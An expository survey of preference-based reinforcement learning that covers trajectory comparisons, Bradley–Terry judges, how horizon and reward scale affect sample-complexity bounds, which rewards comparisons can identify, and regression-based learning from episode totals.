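# Horizon dependence and credit assignment when preferences compare whole trajectories

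## Trajectories, rewards and the noisy comparison

Preference-based reinforcement learning is the study of how a program can learn to act well over many steps when its only feedback is a judgement about which of two finished attempts was better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program receives a number, the reward, after each action and tries to make the sum of these numbers large. These rewards can be hard to obtain. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, where somebody would have to score every manoeuvre in every situation and might refuse. Judging a whole drive is far less work, but if one drive was better than another, any of several thousand small decisions may be the reason. Working out how much each step contributed is the problem of credit assignment.

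### The decision process

The usual model is the finite-horizon Markov decision process, which runs in episodes of H steps, where H is the horizon. At each step the learner is in some state and picks an action. The environment then draws the next state from a distribution that depends on the current state and action, and sometimes on the step number, but not on anything earlier (hence "Markov"). Each state-action pair (s, a) has a per-step reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1, which can vary with the step h. S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

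In a small example, a learner walks through ten rooms in a fixed order, so H = 10. Each room has two levers, and the learner moves on to the next room whichever one it pulls. One lever in each room gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the learner does not know which is which. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) uses a chain of this shape, with one state per step and two actions, to prove a lower bound. The learner has nothing to learn about the transitions, so any difficulty must come from the feedback.

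A trajectory τ is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. The chain has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible trajectories. The return R(τ) is the sum of the trajectory's per-step rewards, so a trajectory in which the learner pulls the rewarded lever in seven rooms has a return of 7.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and its value is its average return. In the chain, the policy that flips a coin in every room has value 5 and the best policy has value 10. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best. One that pulls the right lever in nine rooms and flips a coin in the tenth has value 9.5, so it is 0.5-optimal. When the return is a sum of per-step rewards, some best policy depends only on the current state and step. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) allows scores that do not split into per-step parts, and there the best policy may need to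 depend on the whole episode so far.

### Three kinds of feedback

The same episode can leave the learner with very different amounts of information.

| Feedback | What the learner sees | In the ten-room chain |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step | a reward after every action | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Total-reward | one number per episode, whose mean is the return | 7 |
| Trajectory comparison | which of two trajectories a judge preferred | "the first" |

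Per-step rewards determine their sum but, as Efroni and colleagues point out, cannot in general be recovered from it. Comparisons arguably contain even less information because, as Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) observe in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, one can always construct preferences from rewards.

If the rewards carry no noise, a learner with per-step feedback can identify the rewarding lever in every room after a single episode, because if the lever it pulled gave no reward, the other one does. A learner that sees only exact totals can repeat the episode with the lever changed in one room at a time and see whether the total rises or falls by 1. Eleven episodes are then enough for ten rooms.

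Total rewards are seldom observed exactly, though, and researchers differ on how much noise they allow. In the model of Efroni and colleagues, the total is a sum of H independent noisy rewards, so its standard deviation is at most √H/2, about 1.6 in the chain. Ren and Xie require only that the label lie between 0 and H and average to the return. For a return of 7, they would therefore allow a label that is 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, which has a standard deviation of about 4.6. Both models count as total-reward feedback, but a learner needs many more of the noisier labels to estimate the same return to the same accuracy.

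### The comparison model

For comparisons, most of the theory assumes that the judge's answer depends on the two returns and on chance:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = link(γ × (R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))

The link function turns a difference of returns into a probability. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let it be any increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The factor γ is the preference sharpness, and a small γ means a noisier judge. The most common choice of link is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Written out, the probability that τ₁ wins is

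e^(γR(τ₁)) / (e^(γR(τ₁)) + e^(γR(τ₂))),

which is the same thing as the logistic function of γ times the difference.

If two trajectories have returns of 7 and 6 and γ = 1, the judge prefers the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Returns of 2 and 1 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. With γ = 0.1 the probability drops to about 0.52, barely above chance. Returns of 10 and 0 with γ = 1 give a probability above 0.9999. The logistic curve is nearly flat at such large differences, which loosens the bounds through the flatness constant κ, defined as one over the smallest slope of the link on the range of possible return differences.

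In the chain, the learner can still change one lever at a time and ask for a comparison, but each answer is now wrong about 27% of the time. If it repeats each comparison eleven times and takes the majority answer, it decides one room correctly about 95% of the time. With γ = 1, this naive method takes about 110 comparisons for ten rooms and gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A learner with a fixed dataset cannot choose its pairs, which will usually differ in several rooms at once.

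Noise in the comparisons can help identify the better policy. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one policy earns a return of 1 in a tenth of its episodes and 0 in the rest, while another earns 0.01 every time. The first has ten times the value, yet a judge who never errs will prefer the second in nine comparisons out of ten. If a Bradley–Terry judge with γ = 1 compares the same two policies, the first wins 73% of the comparisons in which it earned 1 and just under 50% of the others, which comes to about 52% overall. The better policy now comes out ahead because this judge's error rate depends on the size of the difference in return, whereas an error-free judge reveals only the sign of the difference.

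### What the bounds count

Theorists measure the difficulty of a learning problem by its sample complexity or its regret. Sample complexity is the number of trajectories or comparisons needed to find an ε-optimal policy, usually with an allowed failure probability δ. Regret is the total reward lost over all episodes compared with always playing the best policy, and it is a suitable measure when mistakes made during learning matter. When learning from comparisons, the learner plays two policies per round, and Pacchiano and colleagues define the regret for that round as the average of the two policies' losses.

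An upper bound is a number of episodes that is enough for a particular algorithm on every problem in a class. A lower bound is a number of episodes that every algorithm needs on at least one problem in the class, though that problem may differ from one algorithm to another. When the two bounds agree up to constants and logarithmic factors, the difficulty of the class is known.

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound for per-step feedback of order H³SA/ε² episodes (times log(1/δ)) when the transition probabilities may change from step to step. An existing algorithm matches it. The construction behind the bound shows where the powers of H come from. The learner starts in a waiting state, chooses when to leave, moves down a tree of states to a leaf and takes one action there. Exactly one combination of moment, leaf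 and action slightly raises the chance of reaching a good state that gives a reward of 1 on each of the many remaining steps. There are about H × S × A combinations to try. Since the good state is worth about H, a difference of ε in value corresponds to a difference of ε/H in probability, and detecting that takes about (H/ε)² attempts per combination. Multiplying by the number of combinations gives H³SA/ε². If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, one factor of H disappears.

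The same paper has a regret bound of order √(H³SAT) over T episodes. Dividing by T gives the average loss per episode, and setting that equal to ε gives T = H³SA/ε² again.

Comparisons, episodes and environment steps are often confused when counting data. A thousand comparisons in the ten-room chain, each between two fresh trajectories, use 2,000 episodes and 20,000 environment steps. Xu and colleagues count steps and comparisons separately because a human judgement often costs more than a run of the environment. The lower bound they carry over from per-step feedback is of order HSA/ε² in steps and SA/ε² in comparisons, and the extra H is only the length of an episode. The ratio of comparisons to episodes can also vary. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues compares trajectories with one fixed reference trajectory, queries each pair many times, and makes no query when it can already predict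 the return difference well enough. The letter T also changes meaning between papers. It is the number of episodes for Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, environment steps for Efroni and colleagues, and rounds in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* by Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025). The main algorithm in that last paper runs H episodes in every round, so H² rounds are H³ episodes.

The state count S needs the same care. Some authors give each step its own set of states and count all of them, so S can contain a factor of H. The chain then has S = 10, whereas counting only the states available at any one step gives S = 1.

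### Two scales for the return

Differences in reward scale are the largest source of false comparisons between papers. Ren and Xie, like Efroni and colleagues, let each per-step reward range from 0 to 1, so returns can reach H. Chen and colleagues scale the rewards so that the whole return lies between 0 and 1. If H is 100, an error of 0.5 is 0.5% of the range on the first scale and half the range on the second.

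Dividing every reward by H converts the long scale to the unit scale. The best policy stays the same and every value shrinks by a factor of H, so accuracy ε on the unit scale is equivalent to accuracy Hε on the long scale. Replacing ε with Hε therefore turns a long-scale bound of H^a/ε² into a unit-scale bound of H^(a−2)/ε². Converting from the unit scale to the long scale adds two to the exponent of H. A regret bound changes by a single factor of H. The table applies this conversion to three bounds on the number of episodes, all proportional to 1/ε².

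| Bound | Published power of H | Each reward up to 1 | Return up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwiche Domingues and colleagues: per-step feedback, lower bound | H³ | H³ | H |
| Ren and Xie: total-reward feedback, fixed dataset | H⁴ | H⁴ | H² |
| Chen and colleagues: total-reward feedback, online, upper bound | H³ | H⁵ | H³ |

On a common scale, the H³ bound of Chen and colleagues is worse than the H⁴ bound of Ren and Xie by a factor of H, although it looks better as published. The two bounds still describe different tasks, since one learner explores and the other has a fixed dataset. Each bound also has its own factor for coverage, which is how well the available data can represent the policies that matter.

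The conversion divides rewards by H, so each is at most 1/H. This is stricter than requiring the total to be at most 1, which allows a single step to carry all the reward. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) separate the two conditions in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* and note that a guarantee under the looser one also holds under the stricter one. The H⁵ in the table is therefore a valid upper bound. The reverse does not follow, so the H² for Ren and Xie's algorithm covers only problems in which each reward is at most 1/H.

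How much a long horizon appears to matter can depend on how returns are scaled. Wang and colleagues show that with per-step feedback, returns of at most 1 and the same transition probabilities at every step, the number of episodes needed grows only logarithmically with H, though their bound is worse than others in S, A and ε. On that scale, per-step learners need few extra episodes when the horizon is long, which makes them a demanding baseline for learners with weaker feedback.

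In comparisons, the effect of γ depends on the scale of the returns. If returns of 7 and 6 are divided by H = 10 while γ stays at 1, the probability of preferring the better trajectory falls from 0.73 to about 0.52. Describing the same judge on the new scale requires multiplying γ by H. Two theorems that treat γ as a constant, one on each scale, are therefore about different judges. On the unit scale with γ = 1, even the best possible trajectory beats the worst only 73% of the time.

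### What might the learner lose?

With the units and the scale fixed, the question is how many more episodes or comparisons a learner needs, for the same class of problems and the same ε, when it sees comparisons instead of per-step rewards. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions about coverage, learning from feedback on whole outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from per-step feedback, up to polynomial factors in the horizon. This disputes the common expectation that the loss is severe because one label has to cover H decisions. The result rules out an exponential penalty under their assumptions, but polynomial factors can still be large. At H = 100, one factor of H multiplies the data by a hundred, and two multiply it by ten thousand. A one-bit comparison may multiply the data again by a constant, by a further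 power of H, or, where the assumptions fail, by an exponential factor.

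## Which per-step rewards comparisons can identify

Some facts about the rewards stay out of a learner's reach however many comparisons it collects. To see which, suppose that data are unlimited and that the judge answers the question about every pair of trajectories as often as the learner likes. The share of answers in favour of τ₁ then settles at its exact probability p, and a learner that knows the link function and γ can work backwards from p to the difference in return. In the Bradley–Terry model,

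R(τ₁) − R(τ₂) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / γ,

which turns the earlier 73% at γ = 1 back into a difference of about 1. The learner now has a complete and exact list of return differences. This is still not enough to work out what each step earned, although the missing part often does no harm.

### Returns as visit counts

Write the unknown rewards as one long vector r, with an entry for every combination of step, state and action. Write each trajectory as a vector φ(τ) of the same length, which counts the trajectory's visits to each combination. The return is then φ(τ) · r (multiply matching entries and add up the products), and a difference of returns is

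R(τ₁) − R(τ₂) = (φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)) · r.

Comparisons therefore give information about r only through its dot products with differences of count vectors. If a change v to the rewards satisfies (φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)) · v = 0 for every pair the judge sees, the judge's answers cannot distinguish r from r + v, however many there are.

The smallest useful case has one state, two actions (a and b) and two steps. There are four unknown rewards and four trajectories.

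| Trajectory | r₁(a) | r₁(b) | r₂(a) | r₂(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ba | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The judge can compare six pairs. Comparing aa with ba, or ab with bb, gives the difference (1, −1, 0, 0), which measures r₁(a) − r₁(b). Comparing aa with ab, or ba with bb, gives (0, 0, 1, −1), which measures r₂(a) − r₂(b). The other two pairs add no information, since aa against bb gives the sum of those two vectors and ab against ba gives the first minus the second. The six differences therefore have rank 2, but there are four unknown rewards. The comparisons cannot detect changes in two directions: (1, 1, 0, 0), which adds a constant to both rewards at step 1, and (0, 0, 1, 1), which does the same at step 2.

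For instance, the rewards (0.6, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5) give the four trajectories returns of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.7. Lowering both rewards at step 1 by 0.2 and raising both at step 2 by 0.4 gives (0.4, 0, 0.7, 0.9). Every return rises by 0.2, so the differences between returns stay the same.

Exact total rewards would additionally reveal only the overall rise of 0.2. They would not distinguish (0.6, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5) from (0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6), which has the same four totals. In the ten-room chain, with 20 unknown rewards, comparisons determine ten numbers and exact totals determine eleven, which is why the learner with exact totals needed eleven episodes. The extra number is the overall level of the returns, which does not affect which policy is best.

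### Changes that leave every policy's rank alone

When all trajectories have the same length, each receives exactly one reward at each step, so adding a constant to all possible rewards at one step raises every return equally. Every policy's value rises by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

With more than one state, credit can also move between steps. Suppose the learner starts in a hall and can go left to room L or right to room R, each of which has two levers. Subtracting 1 from the reward for each lever in L and adding 1 to the reward for going left changes no trajectory's return, because every trajectory that goes left also pulls a lever in L. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons whether the learner earned that point by entering the room or by what it did there, but this makes no difference to the choice of policy.

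Both examples are cases of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Attach a number Φ_h(s), the potential, to each state s at each step h, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r_h + Φ_{h+1}(s′) − Φ_h(s).

Along a trajectory, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the return changes only by Φ_{H+1}(last state) − Φ_1(first state). Two conditions make this change the same for all trajectories.

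The potential must be zero at the end of a trajectory. Otherwise trajectories that finish in different states gain different amounts, and a policy could improve its ranking by ending in a favoured state. All possible starting states must have the same potential k, so that every return falls by k. If their potentials differ, a comparison between trajectories from two different starts will reveal the change. A judge who only compares trajectories from the same start would miss it, but this does no harm, because no policy chooses where it starts and every policy's value shifts by the same average amount.

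Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry comparisons of all possible trajectories determine the rewards up to shaping under these two conditions and arbitrary rewards on transitions that the learner can never reach. Their setting has infinitely long trajectories and discounts later rewards, but the argument carries over to a fixed horizon. Suppose that two reward functions give returns that differ by the same constant on every trajectory. If two trajectories share a beginning up to some reachable state and then end differently, the shared beginning contributes the same discrepancy to both, so the discrepancy over the remaining steps must also be the same for both. That remaining discrepancy therefore depends only on the state and the step, which makes it a potential, and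 the discrepancy in a single transition's reward is the difference between the potentials before and after it.

With deterministic transitions, one starting state, A actions and N reachable pairs of step and state, there are N × A unknown rewards. Each reachable pair has a potential that can change without affecting any comparison, so comparisons fix only N × (A − 1) independent combinations of rewards. For the hall and its two rooms, that is three out of six. Random transitions can reduce the ambiguity. Suppose going left leads sometimes to L and sometimes to R, and its reward cannot depend on where the learner ends up. Then adding a point to the reward for going left cannot make up for the point taken from the levers in L, because it would also raise the total for visits to R. Comparing a visit to L with a visit to R therefore shows how the two rooms differ in worth.

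This ambiguity doesn't matter for finding a good policy as long as the environment stays the same. Ren and Xie's guarantee for fixed datasets, for example, bounds the loss in the policy's value, not the error in the per-step rewards. Reusing the learned rewards in another environment is riskier. Suppose every lever in L is worth 1, every lever in R is worth 0.5, and moving earns nothing. A learner might instead assign 1 to going left and 0 to the levers in L, which fits the comparisons equally well. If the corridors are then swapped, so that left leads to R, the learned rewards total 1.5 for going left and 0 for going right, while the true returns are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues caution more generally that their results on which data suffice for an optimal policy assume a fixed environment.

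### Episodes that end early and data with gaps

Adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the learner reaches a goal. If the learned reward is higher by 2 at every step, each step gives +1 and the best policy is never to reach the goal. Yet a judge who compares segments of equal length would give the same answers under both reward functions, because the added constants cancel. In terms of shaping, the constant corresponds to a potential that shrinks to zero at the time limit, so an episode that ends early ends with a nonzero potential.

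The problem disappears if the judge compares whole episodes of different lengths. A three-step route to the goal and a ten-step route have returns of −3 and −10 under the true rewards, but 3 and 10 after the shift, so the judge's preference for the shorter route would rule the shift out. The problem arises only when episodes can end early and comparisons are restricted to equal lengths. Many practical systems compare short segments, which easily leads to that restriction. Knox and colleagues found that learning from summed rewards failed badly in their grid tasks until they added a workaround, and they suspect that this weakness is part of why researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length.

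Gaps in the data can hide which policy is best, whatever the length of the trajectories. In the two-step case, suppose that every trajectory in a dataset begins with a. All differences of count vectors then have zeros in their first two places, so the comparisons cannot determine r₁(a) − r₁(b). The answers are equally consistent with a or b being the better first action, and the best policy is different in each case. The same problem can occur in a dataset that contains every action at every step, if the actions at different steps always vary together. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues avoids this problem because it assumes comparisons between all possible trajectories. Under that assumption, the only rewards left entirely free are ones that no policy can collect.

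### Why errors reveal the scale

Recovering exact return differences depends on the judge making mistakes. An error-free judge reveals only the sign of each difference, so the learner can rank the trajectories by return but cannot tell how much their returns differ.

An ordering of trajectories is enough if transitions are deterministic and all episodes start in the same state, since the learner can repeat the top-ranked trajectory. It is not enough when an action can lead to different outcomes. Knox and colleagues prove this with a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. An error-free judge ranks the winning trajectory first, the safe one second and the losing one last in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which prize is on offer.

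A Bradley–Terry judge with γ = 0.1 would prefer the win to the safe outcome 75% of the time if the prize is 11 and 71% of the time if it is 9. With enough answers, the learner can tell these apart. At γ = 1, the judge would choose the safe outcome only about 2 times in 100,000 if the prize is 11 and 12 times in 100,000 if it is 9. The prize is still identifiable, because identifiability assumes unlimited data, but the learner would need an enormous number of answers to distinguish the two cases.

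Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward. One kind is preferences between lotteries, which are random mixtures of trajectories that the judge ranks by average return. A policy in a random environment produces such a lottery.

| What the learner knows exactly | What stays undetermined | Enough for an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The return of every trajectory | Shaping with potential 0 at the start | Yes |
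| Bradley–Terry probabilities for every pair, with γ known | Shaping with one shared potential at the start | Yes |
| Error-free preferences between lotteries | The same shaping, and the scale of the rewards | Yes |
| Error-free preferences between single trajectories | At least the same shaping and the scale, and in some environments more | Not always |

In all four rows, comparisons also cannot determine the rewards of unreachable transitions. If γ is unknown, comparisons in the second row cannot determine the scale of the rewards either, because doubling all rewards and halving γ gives the same probabilities. This is harmless, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. The comparisons still determine the ratios between return differences, which are what the learner needs to evaluate a gamble.

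Noise helps in this way only if the learner assumes the right link. A judge who picks the worse trajectory 10% of the time, however much worse it is, is noisy but conveys only an ordering. A learner that wrongly assumes the logistic link would place the win as far above the safe outcome as the loss is below it, and would conclude that the gamble and the safe action are equally good whatever the prize. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result for noisy comparisons relies heavily on the precise structure of the noise. Knox and colleagues go further and call depending on errors of one specific shape an undesirable crutch, given that noise is usually included in the model to allow for human error.

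### Do people judge by summed reward?

So far we have assumed that the judge compares sums of rewards, with some error. Knox and colleagues dispute that people do this. In one of their examples, two clips show a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it by the end of the clip. In the second, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because only the second contains a penalty, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

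They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. (This regret belongs to a single stretch of behaviour, unlike the regret that a learning algorithm accumulates over all its episodes.) Let V\*(s) be the highest average reward still obtainable from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the same quantity if the next action has to be a. The regret of a segment, a stretch of consecutive steps, is

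regret = Σ (V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)),

summed over its steps. Every optimal action adds zero and every other action adds something positive. The probability of preferring one segment to another is the logistic function of the second segment's regret minus the first's.

If transitions are deterministic, the sum equals V\*(first state) − (summed reward + V\*(last state)). Suppose two segments start five steps from the goal in the grid where each step has a reward of −1. In two steps, one moves to a distance of three and the other to a distance of seven. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that the judge is equally likely to choose either. Their regrets are −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that the judge will choose the first segment 98% of the time. With random transitions, regret also doesn't depend on luck. Buying a lottery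 ticket is an equally bad decision whether the ticket wins or loses, so the regret is the same even though the rewards are very different.

Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons of this kind identify the set of optimal policies. They assume unlimited comparisons between all segments of some fixed length, and a judge who favours the segment with less regret more than half the time. Regret is never negative, and a segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal. The judge therefore ranks all the optimal segments highest, and these show the optimal actions in every state. Any reward function that reproduces the ranking must put the same segments highest, so it has the same optimal policies. The proof does not rely on the judge making errors, holds when episodes vary in length, and does not require the learner to know how the task discounts later rewards.

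This result requires a much more capable judge. To recognise zero regret, the judge must already know, at least implicitly, the best action in every state, and so has done much of the credit assignment before the learner receives an answer. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption will be less true where people lack expertise. The theorem also guarantees only the optimal policies, whereas unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of summed rewards determine the ranking of all policies when trajectory length is fixed.

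The researchers recruited 143 subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to test the two models on people. The task was to drive a delivery van across a 10 × 10 grid, with +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep and small penalties for each move. Subjects learned the rules, with rewards expressed in dollars, and practised driving. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. The researchers dropped 58 subjects who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

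Fit was measured by cross-entropy loss on held-out answers, where lower is better. A coin flip scores 0.69; the summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. This means the summed-reward model gave the answers people chose a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. With the difference in summed reward held constant, subjects' answers also correlated with how promising the first and last states were, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. When the researchers trained policies on these answers, the regret model reached near-optimal driving more often from small batches of roughly 18 to 90 preferences. With larger batches, both models always reached near-optimal driving.

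This is decent evidence that people look beyond the summed reward of a short clip, but the size of the gap is hard to generalise because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, tested a single small grid, and kept only about a third of the subjects. The regret model is also harder to use, because computing regret requires solving for the best policy under each candidate reward function during learning. Knox and colleagues approximate this step, and argue that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, had the same problem at first and has made great progress in reducing it.

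Which model is right matters less when the comparisons are between complete trajectories. If transitions are deterministic and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task, then V\*(first state) is the same for both and V\*(last state) is zero. The two models then give identical probabilities, as they would in the ten-room chain. With random transitions, the probabilities differ. But if the trajectory length is fixed, a learner that wrongly treats regret-based answers as sums of rewards will recover Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) as its per-step reward, up to the harmless changes above. The average total of this reward over an episode is the policy's true value minus the best possible value, so the learner still ranks all policies correctly.

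A deeper departure is a judge with several goals that no single sum can represent. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the judge declare two trajectories incomparable, for instance when one drive is faster and the other safer. They note that with a single objective, a constant shift in the reward is the only change that comparisons cannot detect, but that this no longer holds with several objectives. There is also usually no single best policy to identify in that case, only a set of policies where none beats another on every goal.

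## Learning when only an episode's total reward is seen

A comparison between two trajectories sums each episode's rewards into a single return, then reduces the two returns to a yes-or-no answer. Both steps discard information. We can isolate the effect of the summing by assuming that the learner sees each episode's total reward, along with the states it visited and the actions it took. Efroni and colleagues gave the first regret bounds for this problem, using little more than linear regression.

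### Regressing totals on visit counts

In their model the reward for a state-action pair is the same at every step, so there are S × A unknown rewards. Let d_k be the count vector of episode k, now with one entry per pair, and let V_k be the total the learner observed. Each episode then supplies one noisy linear equation, V_k ≈ d_k · r. After k episodes, the learner chooses the rewards r̂ that minimise

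Σ (d_i · r̂ − V_i)² + λ‖r̂‖²,

where the sum runs over past episodes and the second term is a small penalty on large rewards. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r̂ = A_k⁻¹ Σ d_i V_i, with A_k = Σ d_i d_iᵀ + λI.

A_k is the count covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries grow with the number of visits to each state-action pair, and its off-diagonal entries grow when two pairs occur in the same episodes. The penalty λ keeps the matrix invertible even before the learner has visited every pair.

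The inverse measures how uncertain the learner still is. For any vector of counts x, the error in the predicted return x · r̂ is, with high probability, at most

l × √(xᵀ A_k⁻¹ x),

where l is of order √(SAH), ignoring logarithms. The √H comes from the noise in a total, and the √(SA) is the price of a guarantee that covers every x at once. Choosing an x with a single 1 in it gives the uncertainty about one pair.

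All this requires the learner to know the counts. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026) study a learner that sees the total but not the states it passed through. They prove that the learner's regret must grow at least as fast as A^(H/2) × √K over K episodes, even with only two states at each step. In the ten-room chain, not seeing the states would make no difference, because each step has only one state and the learner knows which levers it pulled. If chance decided which of two rooms came next, the learner would not know which rooms it had visited, so it could not tell which equation the total belongs to.

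### Pairs that always occur together

Suppose that every episode so far has visited pair x once and pair y once, and that the learner knows everything else in the episode to be worth nothing. The true rewards are 0.9 for x and 0.1 for y. After 100 episodes with an average total of 1, and with λ = 1, the matrix and its inverse are

A = [101, 100; 100, 101] and A⁻¹ = [101, −100; −100, 101] / 201.

The regression assigns about 0.50 to each pair. The sum is almost exactly right, but the equal split comes entirely from the penalty, since any other split of the same sum fits the totals just as well. With the data, xᵀA⁻¹x falls from 2 to 0.01 for the sum of the two rewards but stays at 2 for their difference, and more such episodes would not change the value for the difference.

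Just ten episodes that visit x without y, with an average total of 0.9, add 10 to the first diagonal entry of A. This reduces the uncertainty about the difference from 2 to 0.34 and moves the estimates to 0.83 and 0.17. Credit assignment therefore depends on how much the episodes differ from one another, and a large number of similar episodes can't make up for a lack of variety.

The learner needs to separate x and y only if some possible policy visits one more often than the other, and in that case it has to play such a policy.

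### Optimism and linear bandits

In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy reward for it. In a linear bandit, each option is a known vector, and its average reward is the dot product of that vector with an unknown vector. When the transition probabilities are known, learning from total rewards is a linear bandit problem. Each policy π is an option with a known vector d_π of expected visit counts, and its value is d_π · r, where r is the unknown reward vector.

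Efroni and colleagues therefore adapt a standard linear-bandit algorithm called OFUL, which is optimistic. Before each episode it picks the policy with the highest value of

d_π · r̂ + l × √(d_πᵀ A⁻¹ d_π),

the estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty. In the example with 100 identical episodes, take l = 1 for simplicity. A policy that visits both pairs scores 0.995 + 0.10, while a policy that visits only x scores 0.50 + 0.71. The second score is higher, so the learner tries x alone, which is what it needs to do to separate the pairs.

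The regret bound follows from the same formula. With high probability, the best policy's true value is no more than its score, and the chosen policy's score is at least as high as the best policy's score. The chosen policy's true value therefore falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the chosen policy's bonus. Each time the learner plays a policy with a large bonus, the matrix A grows in that direction and later bonuses shrink, so the square-root terms add up to about √(SAHK) over K episodes. Multiplying by l gives a regret of order SAH√K.

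The maximisation is NP-hard in general. The bonus depends on the whole vector of counts and does not split into a sum over steps, so the learner cannot find the best policy by dynamic programming (working backwards from the last step). Thompson sampling is faster to compute and replaces the bonus with random noise. It draws a Gaussian vector with covariance proportional to A⁻¹, adds it to r̂, and plays the best policy for the perturbed rewards. The noise is largest where r̂ is most uncertain, so policies with uncertain values sometimes look best and get tried. The perturbed rewards are still per-step rewards, so dynamic programming handles them easily. However, the regret bound rises to (SA)^(3/2) H√K.

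When the transitions are also unknown, the learner estimates them from observed frequencies and adds a bonus of about H/√n to the reward of a state-action pair it has visited n times. Errors in these estimates do not enter the regression, because it uses actual visit counts instead of the expected counts d_π. The actual counts also explain the variation in total reward that comes from luck, as when a policy reaches a good room only half the time. The full algorithm has a regret bound of S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K, provided that SA is at least H.

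### How much of this comes from summation?

Efroni and colleagues cite H√(SAK) as the best possible regret for the same kind of problem with per-step feedback. Their own bound for unknown transitions is larger by a factor of S^(3/2)A√H, which is 200 with ten states (S), two actions (A) and ten steps (H). Because regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes (K), reaching the same average loss would take 40,000 times as many episodes.

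| Feedback | Transitions | Method | Regret over K episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | known | optimistic | SAH√K |
| Total | known | randomised | (SA)^(3/2) H√K |
| Total | unknown | randomised, with bonus | S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K |
| Per-step | unknown | best possible | H√(SAK) |

The factor of S^(3/2)A√H is the product of three terms, given here in order from the bottom of the table up. Learning the transitions contributes √(SH), and Efroni and colleagues leave open whether its √S can be removed. Replacing the intractable bonus with noise adds a factor of √(SA). Even the optimistic algorithm is worse than the per-step rate by another √(SA), because it treats the problem as a general linear bandit. Efroni and colleagues suspected that this factor might be avoidable too, because vectors of visit counts have far more structure than arbitrary vectors.

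None of these factors proves that summing the rewards itself makes learning harder, and in one simple case it does not. Suppose an episode visits the same state-action pair ten times, and the noise in each reward is independent with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total has a standard deviation of 1.58, and dividing it by ten gives an estimate of the reward with a standard deviation of 0.16. Seeing all ten rewards and averaging them would give the same estimate. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) is consistent with this. It studies episodes divided into equal segments, where the learner sees one total for each segment. The regret bounds that Zhuo and colleagues quote from it have the same power of H regardless of the number of segments.

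### Rewards that change between episodes

Later researchers mostly call total-reward feedback "aggregate bandit feedback" and minimise losses instead of maximising rewards. In *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) let an adversary choose a different loss function for every episode. They measure regret against the single policy that would have done best over all the episodes. A guarantee of this kind also covers the ordinary case, where losses are drawn from a fixed distribution, because an adversary could choose them that way.

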